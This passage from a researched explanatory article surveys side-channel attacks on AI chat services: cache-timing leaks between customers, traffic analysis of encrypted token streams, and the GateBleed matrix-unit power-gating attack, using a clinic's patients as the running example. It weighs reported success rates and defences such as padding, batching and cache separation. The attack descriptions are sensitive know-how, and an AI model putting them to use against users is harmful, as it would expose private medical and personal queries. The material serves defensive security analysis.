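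A service can avoid much of this loss by sharing the public beginning of a prompt and separating customers only where private text starts. Addagada extrapolates that a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones would keep about 93% of the benefit of full sharing, and one with 1,500 shared tokens about 63%. Addagada tested KVGov's protection only in simulation. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests from coding assistants and similar tools and calculated that such a split would raise costs by 1.7 to 2.5%. Outsiders could still confirm that someone uses the shared part. That would matter little to the clinic if its standard instructions are public, but more to a company that treats its instructions as a trade secret.

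Salts do not work for semantic caches, because giving two similar questions different salts does not make them less similar. Each customer needs a separate index of stored answers instead. Without one, in at least 96% of trials on a set of 40 medical topics, Yan and Zhang's attacker correctly picked which of ten candidate topics somebody had asked about, compared with 10% by chance.

### Sharing only what seems safe

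Selective sharing tries to keep more of the benefit of sharing by separating only risky text. SafeKV, the system from *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, treats every new entry as private until automated checks find nothing sensitive in it. According to the reported results that Abu Bakar cites, SafeKV blocked more than 94% of attacks on average, and on one very large model it cut the added delay before the first token from about 50% to 12%.

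SafeKV's weakness is that it must judge which text is sensitive. The original code was not public, so Pennas and colleagues built their own version. It missed remarks such as "I pick up insulin weekly", which reveals a diagnosis without naming one. When its simple rules could not decide, it passed the text to a small language model, which took 2.6 seconds on average in their main test. Other customers could not reuse the text during that time.

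CacheSolidarity, a system by Pennas and colleagues, tracks who reuses text, regardless of its meaning. It records which customer created each cached block. When a second customer matches a block, the system allows the match but marks the block. After that, only the customer who created the text that follows the block can reuse that text. This adds about 0.007 milliseconds per request. Across their workloads, performance stayed within 5 to 10% of full sharing.

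In the same tests, CacheSolidarity protected 96.1% of prompts that contained secrets and SafeKV protected 97.0%. CacheSolidarity's gaps are easier to predict. It does not protect a secret in the first block, or one that the attacker guesses on the first try. The second gap matters for the clinic because an attacker who wants to confirm a suspicion about a patient may need only one guess. Pennas and colleagues themselves recommend separate caches where security must be absolute.

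Sun and Xiao's work makes another part of CacheSolidarity look less safe. To reduce overhead, the system can switch off its protection when load makes the first-token times of cached and uncached prompts overlap. Under those conditions, Sun and Xiao's attacker could still detect matches from other requests, which a check of first-token times alone would miss. They tested CacheSolidarity with its protection always on, and even then the attacker could detect the first match between customers, with an advantage of about 0.98, as well as the marks that the system leaves on shared blocks.

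### Hiding the time difference

A provider could instead let customers share the cache and delay fast answers so that they look slow. Yan and Zhang's Mirage does this only when it detects signs of an attack. It counts how many different continuations each account tries after the same sensitive opening. By default, the first continuation is not delayed, but a second in quick succession triggers protection. Mirage then delays the whole answer, so that the first token arrives when it would have without the cache and later tokens keep their natural spacing. The GPU works on other requests during the delay.

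In Yan and Zhang's tests, Mirage cut the success of the EarlyBird and InputSnatch attacks to 0.4% or less on all three models. A legitimate first visit to a sensitive prompt took 150 milliseconds, the same as without protection. Requests during an attack took 418 milliseconds. The median delay for public prompts was within 1.5% of an undefended server's.

Yan and Zhang also prove a bound on how much each delayed answer can reveal, but the proof requires the system to recognise the opening as sensitive, group all of an attacker's guesses under it, and make the delayed answers closely resemble real uncached ones. A classifier trained to tell the two apart scored an AUROC of 0.53, slightly better than chance. Mirage counts each logged-in account separately, so its protection also depends on how hard it is for one person to open several.

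Sun and Xiao's findings suggest that disguising the matching request is not enough. They evaluated an idealised defence that makes this request look exactly like an uncached one and leaves the rest of the server unchanged. The attacker's advantage was still 0.96 to 0.99, because requests queued behind the matching one finished early. Mirage also gets its speed by giving the saved GPU time to waiting requests, so it seems to have the same weakness. Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage, however, and its extra delays could make such an attack harder.

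Random delays work no better unless they are very long. In Addagada's simulation, noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds stopped a model of PromptPeek almost completely but had no effect on a model of InputSnatch. On Sun and Xiao's idle server, the same noise left the attacker with an advantage of about 0.99 for texts of 1,024 tokens or more. Reducing the advantage to 0.1 took random delays averaging between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response, depending on the attack.

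Sun and Xiao argue that no better way of hiding matches can avoid this trade-off, because if customers get faster answers from what others have sent, an attacker can observe the speedup too. They prove that an ordinary customer's gain from other accounts' text is at most roughly proportional to the leakage the provider allows. With no leakage, customers gain nothing from each other's text and only the provider can keep the savings.

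Sun and Xiao also describe how a provider could do that on a single server. It would release each answer when it would have been ready without sharing between customers, and leave the GPU idle for the time saved. Because the provider does not know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, it has to add a safety margin to every step that might contain a match, even if none occurs. Under heavy load, those margins can add up to more time than the matches save. They therefore recommend separate caches for each group of users who do not trust one another. The groups should be defined by whoever knows which users belong in each, which in the clinic's case is the clinic, since only it can tell its patients apart.

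## An eavesdropper who records encrypted traffic

An eavesdropper on the clinic's guest Wi-Fi records the encrypted packets between a patient's phone and the assistant, and analyzes their sizes and arrival times. Separate prefix caches would not protect patients from this attack, because the eavesdropper does not need to share anything on the server.

Besides internet providers and people on the same wireless network, an employer, hotel or hospital can record whatever crosses its own network. McDonald and Bar Or add governments, which might want to know who is discussing political dissent. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, point out that an attacker outside the traffic's path can sometimes redirect it through their own machine. A VPN (virtual private network) hides the traffic from the local Wi-Fi but gives the VPN's operator the same view. It may not hide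 traffic patterns either, since according to *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), traffic sent through a VPN or the anonymity network Tor often still reveals which websites a person visited.

TLS hides the words in these packets but not the packets' length or timing. Applications can disguise the length with padding, but few AI services used to do so. Weiss and colleagues examined 16 services and found that 11 exposed the length of individual tokens and three more may have. The exceptions were Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot.

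### Token length and computing effort

The size of a packet shows how much text it carries. If a service sends one token per packet, the eavesdropper sees the sentence "I have an itchy rash." as the lengths 1, 5, 3, 6, 5 and 1, because most tokens include the space before the word and the full stop is a token of its own. These lengths restrict which words the answer can contain.

The gaps between packets show how long the server worked on each token. Because speculative decoding produces predictable text faster than surprising text, the gaps indicate how predictable the answer is at each point, but not which words it uses.

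Packet size is a more reliable signal than the gaps between packets. Network congestion and server load both affect the gaps, but congestion does not change how many bytes the service put in a packet. Size can also indicate computing effort, because some servers send all the tokens from one step together, and the packet's size then shows how many of the small model's guesses were right.

### Reconstructing answers from token lengths

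Many sentences fit the same sequence of lengths. Weiss and colleagues give the example "She has a ____ and a ____", where the missing nouns have four and five letters. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter ones, so the blanks allow at least 796,400 sentences. To narrow the choice, Weiss and colleagues trained language models to translate length sequences into English, using GPT-4's answers to about 570,000 general questions. One model guessed the opening of an answer, and another guessed each later part with the previous guess as context.

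On 10,000 new answers, the guess matched the topic of the opening segment, roughly a sentence, in 54.5% of cases and reproduced it exactly in 13.8%. For whole answers, the rates were 38% and 0.3%. The paper's headline figures, 29% of answers reconstructed and 55% of topics inferred, describe only the openings. In recorded traffic, the attack identified the topic of the opening in 38% of cases on ChatGPT's website and 41% on Microsoft's Copilot at quiet times. The rate was 18% on OpenAI's programming interface (API), which sent tokens in pairs.

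Weiss and colleagues counted a topic as identified when a program that compares meanings scored the guess above 0.5, which is a lenient test for medical questions. One guess said that alcohol can harm "sleep patterns" where the real answer said "liver function", yet it scored 0.66 and counted as a success. The attack also depended on knowing the chatbot's style. A version trained on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's answers succeeded on about 5% of openings.

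### Timing the speed-ups

Carlini and Nasr reported in October 2024 that the gaps between packets also leak information. On open-source systems with five different speed-ups, including speculative decoding, an eavesdropper could almost always distinguish a request for the numbers 1 to 50 from a request for 50 random numbers. Carlini and Nasr then simulated longer conversations in which a user wanted either medical advice or help with programming. By the end of these conversations, the eavesdropper picked the right topic 89.5% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the speed-up.

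Commercial models became easier to attack as their providers made them faster. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took equally long on easy and hard questions. A January 2024 preview was 10% faster on easy questions, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast on them. The eavesdropper could tell the two number requests apart with 94.7% accuracy on GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable OpenAI model that Carlini and Nasr tested. On Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the first attempt reached only 60% because the server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, which obscured the time gaps between tokens. Accuracy rose to 100% when Carlini and Nasr used packet sizes to estimate how many tokens each packet held.

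Distinguishing between more realistic alternatives was harder. On ChatGPT's website, using both sizes and gaps, the eavesdropper told medical questions from programming questions after a single message with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. Identifying an answer's language from ten options succeeded about half the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

An eavesdropper also has to keep their training recordings up to date. Carlini and Nasr trained their attack on one day and repeated it for a month. It kept working against the Claude models, but its accuracy declined slowly against GPT-4 and dropped suddenly to chance against GPT-3.5, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

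The active attack, in which the eavesdropper also controls part of the prompt, was much more accurate. When the victim's device sent the same hidden question with 100 different additions, the eavesdropper could use the timings to identify the question perfectly among 1,000 candidates on all five open-source systems.

### Recognising one of fifty questions

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) compared the two signals directly in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*. They imagined a medical chatbot that answers 50 known questions about diseases. The eavesdropper records the answer to each question up to 30 times, trains a classifier on the recordings, and then tries to recognise a patient's question. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

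When the server was more than 1,500 miles from the user, an eavesdropper could identify the question 77.6% of the time from packet sizes, but only 14.4% of the time from the gaps between packets. Under simulated heavy load, accuracy using gaps fell to 6.4%, while accuracy using sizes did not change. These figures are for the model's more predictable setting. When Wei and colleagues let it vary its wording more, accuracy using sizes fell to 24%. Other forms of speculative decoding leaked more. REST, which takes its guesses from a store of earlier text instead of a small model, leaked the most, and the eavesdropper was right almost every time at either setting.

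These results depend on the patient using one of the 50 known wordings. When Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase the questions, accuracy on the three methods they tested fell to between 19% and 40%. They also trained the classifier on a separate list of common diseases and counted any disease with similar symptoms as a correct guess. It then succeeded in 23% to 36% of cases, compared with 6% for guessing. That is still too unreliable for an eavesdropper to conclude much about one patient.

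REST also exposes the contents of its store to remote users. A user who sees several tokens arrive together knows that the store contains that phrase. By sending many prompts, Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 different phrases in three hours from a store built on 120,000 conversations. An operator can avoid this by filling the store with only public text.

### Finding one topic in a crowd

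An internet provider searching all its customers' conversations for a sensitive topic does not know the possible questions in advance. *Whisper Leak*, which McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft published in November 2025, comes closer to this situation. They wrote 100 questions about one target topic, the legality of money laundering, and sent each one 100 times to 28 models from major providers, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to separate the two groups by packet sizes and the time between packets, then tested the classifiers on wordings of the target question held back from training.

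The researchers measured success by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the eavesdropper flags. An eavesdropper who flags more conversations catches more of the on-topic ones but usually raises more false alarms. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and one that guesses at random scores the share of on-topic conversations in the test, which was nearly half.

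McDonald and Bar Or report that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but their results for individual models show 13 at 98% or more and 17 above 97%. Google's Gemini models scored between 82% and 84%, and Amazon's Nova models between 71% and 78%. Packet sizes were usually more useful to the classifiers than the gaps between packets. For Mistral Large, the best classifier scored 100% from sizes alone and 64% from gaps alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent about 18 tokens at a time, which hides the length of each token, and gaps gave a higher score (83%) than sizes (79%).

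Few real conversations are about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or projected results for traffic in which only one conversation in 10,000 is on that topic. For the same 17 models, they project that an eavesdropper could flag 20% of the on-topic conversations with no false alarms (100% precision).

The test was too small to show this. Suppose an internet provider records a million ordinary conversations and 100 about money laundering. At 20% recall, the classifier flags 20 of the 100. The number of false alarms depends on how often it wrongly flags an ordinary conversation, which the study could measure on at most 11,716 background questions. If the true rate were 3 in 11,716, a test of that size would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. At that rate, the million ordinary conversations would produce about 256 false alarms, so only 20 of the 276 flagged conversations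 would be about money laundering, a precision of about 7%.

The published figures suggest that the test was smaller still. For four models, precision falls from 100% to exactly 10.5% when recall rises to 50%. One false alarm would produce that number if the test used about 2,340 background questions, a fifth of the total. By the same reasoning, a test with only 2,340 questions and no false alarms is consistent with a precision as low as 1.5%. The real precision could be far higher, but the data cannot show where it falls between 1.5% and 100%.

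McDonald and Bar Or describe the projections as extrapolations, recommend reading them conservatively, and note that varied real traffic and network noise could weaken the attack. They also give reasons why the risk could be higher. In an extended test with 121,111 recordings from one model, the classifiers kept improving as they received more data. Long conversations would give an eavesdropper more traffic to analyze than the single answers in the study. Somebody who watches the same person for weeks could also wait for several suspicious conversations before drawing a conclusion.

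The eavesdropper's precision also depends heavily on how common the topic is. If one conversation in 100 were on the topic, a false-alarm rate of 3 in 11,716 and a recall of 20% would give a precision of about 89%. An eavesdropper on the clinic's guest Wi-Fi who is looking for a common topic such as pregnancy is closer to this case than to the internet provider's. But the clinic's other traffic also consists of medical questions, which are probably harder to distinguish from the target topic than random Quora questions are.

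### Tests with a known list of answers

Many studies use closed-world tests, in which every conversation belongs to one of the classifier's categories. In real traffic, a classifier that must choose a category will also label conversations that belong to none of them. Closed-world accuracy therefore shows that the traffic reveals information about the conversations, but not how often an eavesdropper would be right in practice.

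A closed-world test can still be realistic for some services. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, built structured medical prompts that described symptoms and asked the assistant to choose the matching disease from a list, as a clinic's form might. With ten possible labels, their classifier was right 73% to 98% of the time, depending on the service. The lowest figure was for GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, where nearly all the information came from packet sizes. The number of tokens that arrived together, which reflects computing effort, gave only 11% accuracy on its own, little better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues then used language models to rebuild whole conversations, and report recovering about 70% of the information in each on average. Their eavesdropper had already collected thousands of similar conversations from the same application.

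The broadest recent study is Pouryousef and colleagues' benchmark of September 2026. It contains 60,000 conversations, made by sending 60 prompts to ten models 100 times each, and 2,838 tasks carried out by groups of AI agents that call a model repeatedly. The abstract reports 97.7% accuracy for identifying the model, 76.7% for the category of prompt and up to 90.7% for the agents' task. The main experiments in the paper give somewhat lower figures:

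| What the eavesdropper identifies | Choices | Guessing | Main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10 | 10% | 95.7% |
| Category of prompt, from the answer alone | 6 | 16.7% | 67.4% |
| Task of a group of agents | 10 | 10% | 85.3% to 86.0% |

All ten models are small and open, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, and they ran on the researchers' own server. The results therefore do not show how well the attack would work against a commercial service with many simultaneous customers.

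The benchmark is more useful for showing which features of the traffic reveal information. Features of bursts (runs of packets in one direction) identified the model 94.2% of the time on their own, compared with 66.5% for timing features. Two models built on the same base model were still easy to tell apart, so the eavesdropper recognises a particular deployment, including its training and serving software. The size of the user's request alone revealed the category of prompt 51.7% of the time, because a text to summarise, for example, is longer than a riddle. In the answer's packets, timing was the best single signal of the category, at 55.4%, ahead of packet size at 49.1%. The classifier most often confused programming with mathematics, since both produce similar step-by-step answers.

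The eavesdropper identified the model less accurately after changes it had not trained on. Accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when extra instructions surrounded the prompts. Increasing the number of candidate models from five to twenty had a smaller effect, reducing accuracy from 98.5% to 92.2%.

An eavesdropper who saw the packets of only one agent in a group identified the task 66.5% of the time when the agents communicated directly, and 78% of the time when a central planner coordinated them. However, a classifier trained on one of these arrangements and tested on the other reached only 52% accuracy.

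### What remains after padding, batching and extra packets

A service can disguise its traffic by adding random padding to each packet, grouping several tokens into one packet (batching), or injecting fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three defences on GPT-4o mini, where they worked unusually poorly. Wei and colleagues tested stronger versions of padding and batching on their 50 medical questions, and the table gives their results for REST.

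| Defence | Study | Eavesdropper's score before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | McDonald and Bar Or | 97.5% AUPRC | 92.9% | Slightly more traffic |
| Batches of 5 tokens | McDonald and Bar Or | 98.2% AUPRC | 94.8% | Text appears in chunks |
| Injected packets | McDonald and Bar Or | 98.1% AUPRC | 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |
| Random padding of up to 48 bytes | Wei and colleagues | 100% accuracy | 27% | 5 to 8 times as much text data |
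| Batches of 20 decoding steps | Wei and colleagues | 100% accuracy | 52% | Long waits between chunks |
| Padding to a fixed 1,024 bytes | Wei and colleagues | 100% accuracy | 2% (guessing) | 230 times as much text data |

Small drops in AUPRC may matter a great deal for rare topics. In McDonald and Bar Or's projection for one conversation in 10,000, every model with an AUPRC above 97% kept perfect precision at 20% recall, while no model at 93.4% or below had a precision above 1.5%. This helps explain why they think random padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, even though the classifier still scored 92.9%. However, their measurement is not very stable, since the same type of classifier scored 91.3% on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini in the main test, with no padding.

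Batching worked better on most other models, and McDonald and Bar Or conclude that groups of five or more tokens remove most of the risk. But they simulated the batches from recorded traffic, and some services that already sent tokens in groups were still vulnerable. The attack scored 99% against Alibaba's Qwen models, which sent an average of 4.4 tokens at a time, and 91% against Claude 3 Haiku, which sent 6.

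The fixed packet size would increase traffic about eightfold, counting both the text and the formatting data sent with each token. The formatting data took about 150 bytes per token in Carlini and Nasr's recordings of Claude. Wei and colleagues' figure of 230 times the data is much higher because they counted only the text.

An eavesdropper can still see the gaps between fixed-size packets. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) describes a web-browsing defence that fixed packet sizes and failed because attackers turned to timing, and another that added random delays and failed because attackers turned to size and direction. A service can hide the gaps by sending these packets at a constant rate, whether or not a token is ready. For web browsing on Tor, one strong defence of this kind increased delays by 78% and traffic by 135%, according to *The Inevitability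 of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026).

Sending packets at a fixed rate adds less overhead for chatbots because they produce text at a fairly steady pace. Carlini and Nasr calculated that a packet every 80 milliseconds would add less than 10% to the traffic and delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds on average. A packet every 10 milliseconds would cause almost no delay but add between 50% and 300% to the traffic. If the packets also had a fixed size, the eavesdropper would learn little beyond the total length of the answer. Sending the whole answer at once would also hide the individual tokens, but the user would have to wait for it.

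### What the providers changed

Cloudflare, which also hosts AI models, began padding its responses in March 2024 after Weiss and colleagues' attack. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers about their own attack in June 2025 and collected all their main results before the resulting fixes. OpenAI and xAI responded in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft, for the models it hosts on Azure, in October. Other providers declined to act or did not reply.

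OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random text to each piece of a streamed answer, and Mistral does much the same with a parameter called "p", as Paganini explains in *AI chat privacy at risk*. This random padding disguises the sizes of packets but not the gaps between them. OpenAI turns the padding on by default, but developers who trust the network can switch it off to save bandwidth, according to its documentation, *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*. Pouryousef and colleagues' 2026 benchmark tested neither padding nor batching, so it doesn't show how well either works. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey from November, still uses Weiss and colleagues' attack to illustrate leaks at the network level.

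When Microsoft announced the problem, iTnews reported in *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* that there was no sign anyone had used the attack. This is weak reassurance, because an eavesdropper who only records packets leaves no trace at the service.

A provider's fix may also fail to protect the clinic's patients. Zhang and colleagues found that many applications receive padded or grouped text from a provider but send it to their own users one token at a time, without padding. Their classifier identified the medical label 73% of the time from GPT-4o's own API traffic, but 92% of the time from a chatbot built on it with a common web framework. Of the seven kinds of deployment they examined, only the large providers' own chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had thorough protection. If the clinic's assistant relays answers through the clinic's own server,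 the clinic has to pad or group the text it sends to patients.

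## A process on the same processor core

If the clinic's provider runs the assistant on Intel server processors, another program on the same core could time AMX, the processor's matrix unit, to find out whether the model had just used it. With an early-exit model, these timings can give some evidence of whether a patient's record was in the training data.

Kalyanapu and colleagues named this attack GateBleed. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from their group, which is based mainly at North Carolina State University and had a co-author from Intel and some funding from Intel Labs.

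### Why a recently used matrix unit is faster

The AMX unit draws a lot of power, so the processor cuts power to it when it is idle, a technique called power gating. The next program that needs the unit has to wait for it to power up. Kalyanapu and colleagues timed a single matrix multiplication after breaks of different lengths and found five levels of delay. The multiplication took about 50 clock cycles soon after earlier use, and about 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 after longer breaks. The longest delay is about ten microseconds, 400 times the shortest.

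An office photocopier reveals information in a similar way. It has to warm up after a quiet spell, so someone who gets a copy at once knows that a colleague used the machine recently, but not what they copied.

Intel had not documented these levels, so Kalyanapu and colleagues worked out the cause by elimination. They fixed the processor's clock speed, changed the numbers in the matrices, varied the processor's power limit between 126 and 454 watts, and tried two operating systems. The five levels appeared every time. The processor's total power draw also fell in steps as the breaks grew longer, from 142.1 watts with the unit fully on to 138.5 watts at the deepest level, which points to power gating. One idle mode, C1E, kept the unit out of its deepest level, but the longest delay was still about 9,000 cycles.

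Power gating also slows Intel's older vector units, which handle rows of numbers instead of whole matrices, but only by about 150 cycles. A delay of 20,000 cycles is much easier to measure.

### What the attacker sees and needs

After the victim's turn on the core, the attacker's program times a matrix operation of its own. If the operation is fast, some program has used the matrix unit recently, and the attacker knows whether that program was their own. The attacker doesn't time the victim's program, so the attack can work even if it takes the same time to produce every answer.

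Kalyanapu and colleagues (2026) describe how this reveals a model's internal decisions. The attacker submits an input as an ordinary query and repeatedly times the matrix unit while the model processes it. A longer computation keeps the unit busy for longer, so more of the attacker's timings are fast. The share of fast timings therefore indicates how much matrix work the model did on that input.

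The attacker needs to run an unprivileged program on the victim's core, submit queries to the model, and know something about the software library it uses. They don't need the model's answers or confidence scores, or memory shared with the victim. Their program also doesn't have to run at the same moment as the victim's, which some earlier attacks required because they relied on a feature that lets one core run two programs at once.

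GateBleed reveals a secret only if the secret changes how much the model uses the matrix unit. It cannot read the words of a prompt, but it can reveal whether an input was in the training data, because an early-exit model is more confident on such inputs, stops sooner and leaves the unit idle.

### Results on three small models

Kalyanapu and colleagues ran their tests on one server with a Xeon Gold 5420+ processor, using models they had built for the purpose. The first was a mixture-of-experts model that sent each token to one of two experts. Both experts had the same width, but one had 24 layers and the other had between 10 and 22. The second was a six-layer image model that recognised handwritten digits and could stop after the second layer. The third was a 24-layer language model that could stop after the twelfth layer.

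In the table, the true-positive rate is the share of real cases the attacker recognised, and the false-positive rate is the share of other cases the attacker wrongly flagged.

| What the attacker infers | Model | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which expert ran, 8 or more layers apart | Two experts | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Which expert ran, 5 layers apart | Two experts | 90% | 86% | 6% |
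| Which expert ran, 3 layers apart | Two experts | 69% | 62% | 25% |
| Which expert ran, 2 layers apart | Two experts | 46% | 40% | 48% |
| Whether the model stopped early | Image model | 99.72% | 99.99% | 0.54% |
| Whether the model stopped early | Language model | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Whether a record was in the training data | Language model | 81% | 78% | 16% |

The attack on the two experts depended on how much longer one computation was than the other. When the experts differed by only two layers, the attacker did no better than chance.

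For the image model, the short and full computations took essentially the same total time, so someone timing the model's answers would have learned nothing, but the attacker on the same core still recognised early exits almost every time over 20,000 trials. This attack also weakened as the two computations became more alike. When Kalyanapu and colleagues moved the exit so that stopping early skipped three layers instead of four, the AUROC stayed above 0.997, but with two skipped layers it fell to 0.85.

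### How reliable the membership result is

The attacker recognised every early exit of the language model but was right only 81% of the time about whether a sentence came from the training data. Most of the errors therefore came from the model, which was sometimes confident about new sentences and unsure about ones it was trained on. More timings would not correct these errors. In 2026 Kalyanapu and colleagues attributed the 81% to the model with two experts rather than the one with early exits. The conclusion would be the same, because the attacker could also identify perfectly which expert was used when the two differed enough.

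Kalyanapu and colleagues also report 99% accuracy in inferring whether an image was in the image model's training data. However, the detailed rates in their results are for recognising early exits, and a model can also exit early on an image it wasn't trained on.

The paper reports a precision of 0.89 for the membership attack on the language model, meaning that 89% of the records it flags were in the training data. This is inconsistent with the other reported rates if members and non-members are equally common. Out of 100 members and 100 non-members, the attacker would flag 78 and 16 respectively, for a precision of 78/94, or 0.83. The stated accuracy of 81% matches equal numbers, but a precision of 0.89 would require about 62% of the tested records to be members.

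If only one tested record in a hundred was in the training data, the published rates would produce about 20 false alarms for every correct detection. The attack is therefore more useful to someone who has good reason to suspect that a particular record was used, such as an author looking for evidence in a copyright dispute.

### Whether deployed models would leak in the same way

The language model was tiny. Its published dimensions imply about 9 million weights, not counting its vocabulary table, although the 2026 article attributes the result to a billion-parameter model. Kalyanapu and colleagues used 784 English sentences for training and 300 for testing. A model can easily memorise so few sentences, which probably made the gap between its confidence on familiar and new sentences wider than it would be in a model trained on billions of sentences. A model fine-tuned on a few hundred patient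 records could be closer to the one in the experiment.

The result for the two experts depends on a design that common models do not share. Kalyanapu and colleagues say that their model mirrors Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI. But each Mixtral layer has eight experts of the same size, and every token uses two of them, so the choice of experts does not change the amount of matrix computation. Each Mixtral expert is also only part of one layer, whereas the experts in the experiment had 10 to 24 layers each.

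Kalyanapu and colleagues cite research designs that could leak because the size or number of experts varies, but they do not name a deployed model that uses such a design. In 2026 they explained that they had deliberately made their own experts unequal in size and that the model sent most of its training data to the smaller one. They described the 100% and 81% figures as upper bounds.

Kalyanapu and colleagues also searched widely used AI libraries for code in which a private decision determines whether the program performs a matrix multiplication. They list 20 such patterns, including choosing an expert, exiting early and reusing stored results from an earlier prompt. One entry, OpenAI's function-calling interface, cites documentation for a service whose code is not public. The 2026 article describes these patterns as necessary but not sufficient for an attack. Success rates were measured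 only on the purpose-built models, so the list can guide a search for leaks but doesn't establish how many exist. A same-core attacker might be able to detect when the clinic's system reuses a prompt, but there is no published success rate for this.

The evidence that companies already use vulnerable models is also thin. Kalyanapu and colleagues say that Google, Meta, Amazon and Alibaba have deployed adaptive networks, which do more computation for some inputs than for others. They cite a paper on speculative decoding for Google, and papers on ranking search results in stages for Amazon and Alibaba. These systems do vary their computation in this way, but the researchers did not test GateBleed on any of them.

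Kalyanapu and colleagues also report no tests in which the attacker's request shared a batch with other customers' requests, as it normally would on a commercial server. All the requests in a batch would use the matrix unit, so if one stopped early, the others could keep the unit powered, which might hide the early exit. The researchers did find that the signal survived moderate interference from the operating system's scheduling.

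### How often customers share a core

Cloud customers usually rent virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but can share one physical server. The attacker and the model would have to take turns on one of that server's cores. Kalyanapu and colleagues say the signal crosses the boundary between virtual machines, but they give no success rate for attacks across it.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) doesn't let most of its customers share a core. According to its document *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, an ordinary virtual machine keeps its own physical cores for as long as it runs. The exception is a cheaper, "burstable" type for customers who need little computing power. Two of these can run on the same core one after the other, but AWS's software removes all state left by one customer before the next one starts. The document doesn't mention AMX, so it leaves open whether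 "state" includes the AMX unit's power level.

According to Google Cloud's *Dynamic resource management*, the virtual processors of its N4 machines run on whichever physical processor is free. These machines use fifth-generation Intel Xeon chips, and Google Cloud's *CPU platforms* lists AMX as available on fourth-generation Xeon and later. Two customers could therefore take turns on one AMX unit, although Google does not say whether this happens or what it resets between them. An attacker would also have to end up on the same core as the victim, and Google's software moves work between processors and sometimes between servers.

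Google's shared-core machines, including the small e2-medium, switch between virtual processors on one physical core, as Ahmed (2020) explained on a Google Cloud forum. They are not an easier target, because the E2 series runs on older Intel chips and AMD chips that do not have AMX.

These policies apply only to separate virtual machines. If the clinic's provider rents one large virtual machine and runs several customers' programs in it, those programs can take turns on the same cores whatever the cloud company does. The clinic therefore has to ask its provider whether the model uses AMX and whether anyone else's code runs on the same virtual machine.

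### Finding the zeros in a model's weights

A related attack uses AMX to learn about the model itself. Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found in *THOR* that the unit multiplies faster when its matrices contain more zeros. A program with 1,000 multiplications took an average of 54,005 cycles with no zeros, 45,953 with half zeros and 38,747 with only zeros. They suspect that AMX skips work on zeros to save time and power.

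The attacker sent many chosen inputs to the model and timed its replies to find out which of its weights were zero. A non-zero input value adds work only if the weight it is multiplied by is also non-zero, so differences in reply time gradually showed where the zeros were. The attacker had correctly identified 60% of the 64 weights as zero or non-zero after five minutes, and all of them after 50 minutes.

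The attacker's program ran on the same server as the model but could use a different core, so Thor is closer to a co-tenant's attack than a same-core one. It also worked only on a single-layer network. In a deeper network, an attacker chooses only the values that enter the first layer. Dizani and colleagues suggest that the pattern of zeros could give clues about the training data or help someone craft misleading inputs, but they did not demonstrate either.

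### Protected enclaves

Intel's SGX enclaves don't hide the matrix unit's wake-up delays, because all code on the core shares the unit's power level. However, Kalyanapu and colleagues did not report how often an attacker could infer membership or routing from a model in an enclave.

An attacker who controls the operating system can choose which programs share a core with the enclave and can switch off any protection the operating system provides. A cloud provider's rule against core-sharing is therefore no help if the provider is the attacker. The enclave's defence has to be in the hardware, its firmware or the enclave's own code.

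Intel has put the responsibility on the enclave's code in a similar case. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, the German security centre CISPA and Google found that a malicious cloud host could observe memory use, rather than AMX, to infer data from virtual machines protected by Intel's newer TDX technology. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responded that software inside the protected environment can prevent such leaks by following its guidance. For AMX, this would mean writing models so that their use of the matrix unit does not depend on anything secret.

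### Padding, hidden scores and running every expert

Programmers have long used this approach, called constant-time execution, to protect cryptographic software. AWS has published mathematical proofs that secrets have a negligible effect on the timing of its encryption library.

Constant-time execution adds far more computation to AI models. A mixture of experts that normally runs 2 of its 16 experts would have to run all 16 and discard 14 of the results. Kalyanapu and colleagues estimate that this could take up to eight times as long. They also suggest that running every expert might still reveal which one the model needed, but they did not test this. Such a leak seems unlikely if all the experts do the same matrix work in the same order for every input.

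An approach with less overhead is to add dummy instructions to the shorter computation until both take equally long. This hides the difference from someone who times the answers, but ordinary dummy instructions do not use the matrix unit, so the unit still powers down after an early exit and an attacker on the same core detects the delay. The dummy instructions would have to be matrix operations, which use more energy. Kalyanapu and colleagues propose having compilers (the software that translates programs into machine instructions) add them only where a model makes a sensitive decision.

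Many services hide a model's confidence scores because earlier membership inference attacks relied on them. Hiding the scores, rounding them or adding noise to them doesn't stop GateBleed, since the attacker learns about the model's confidence from how much work the model did.

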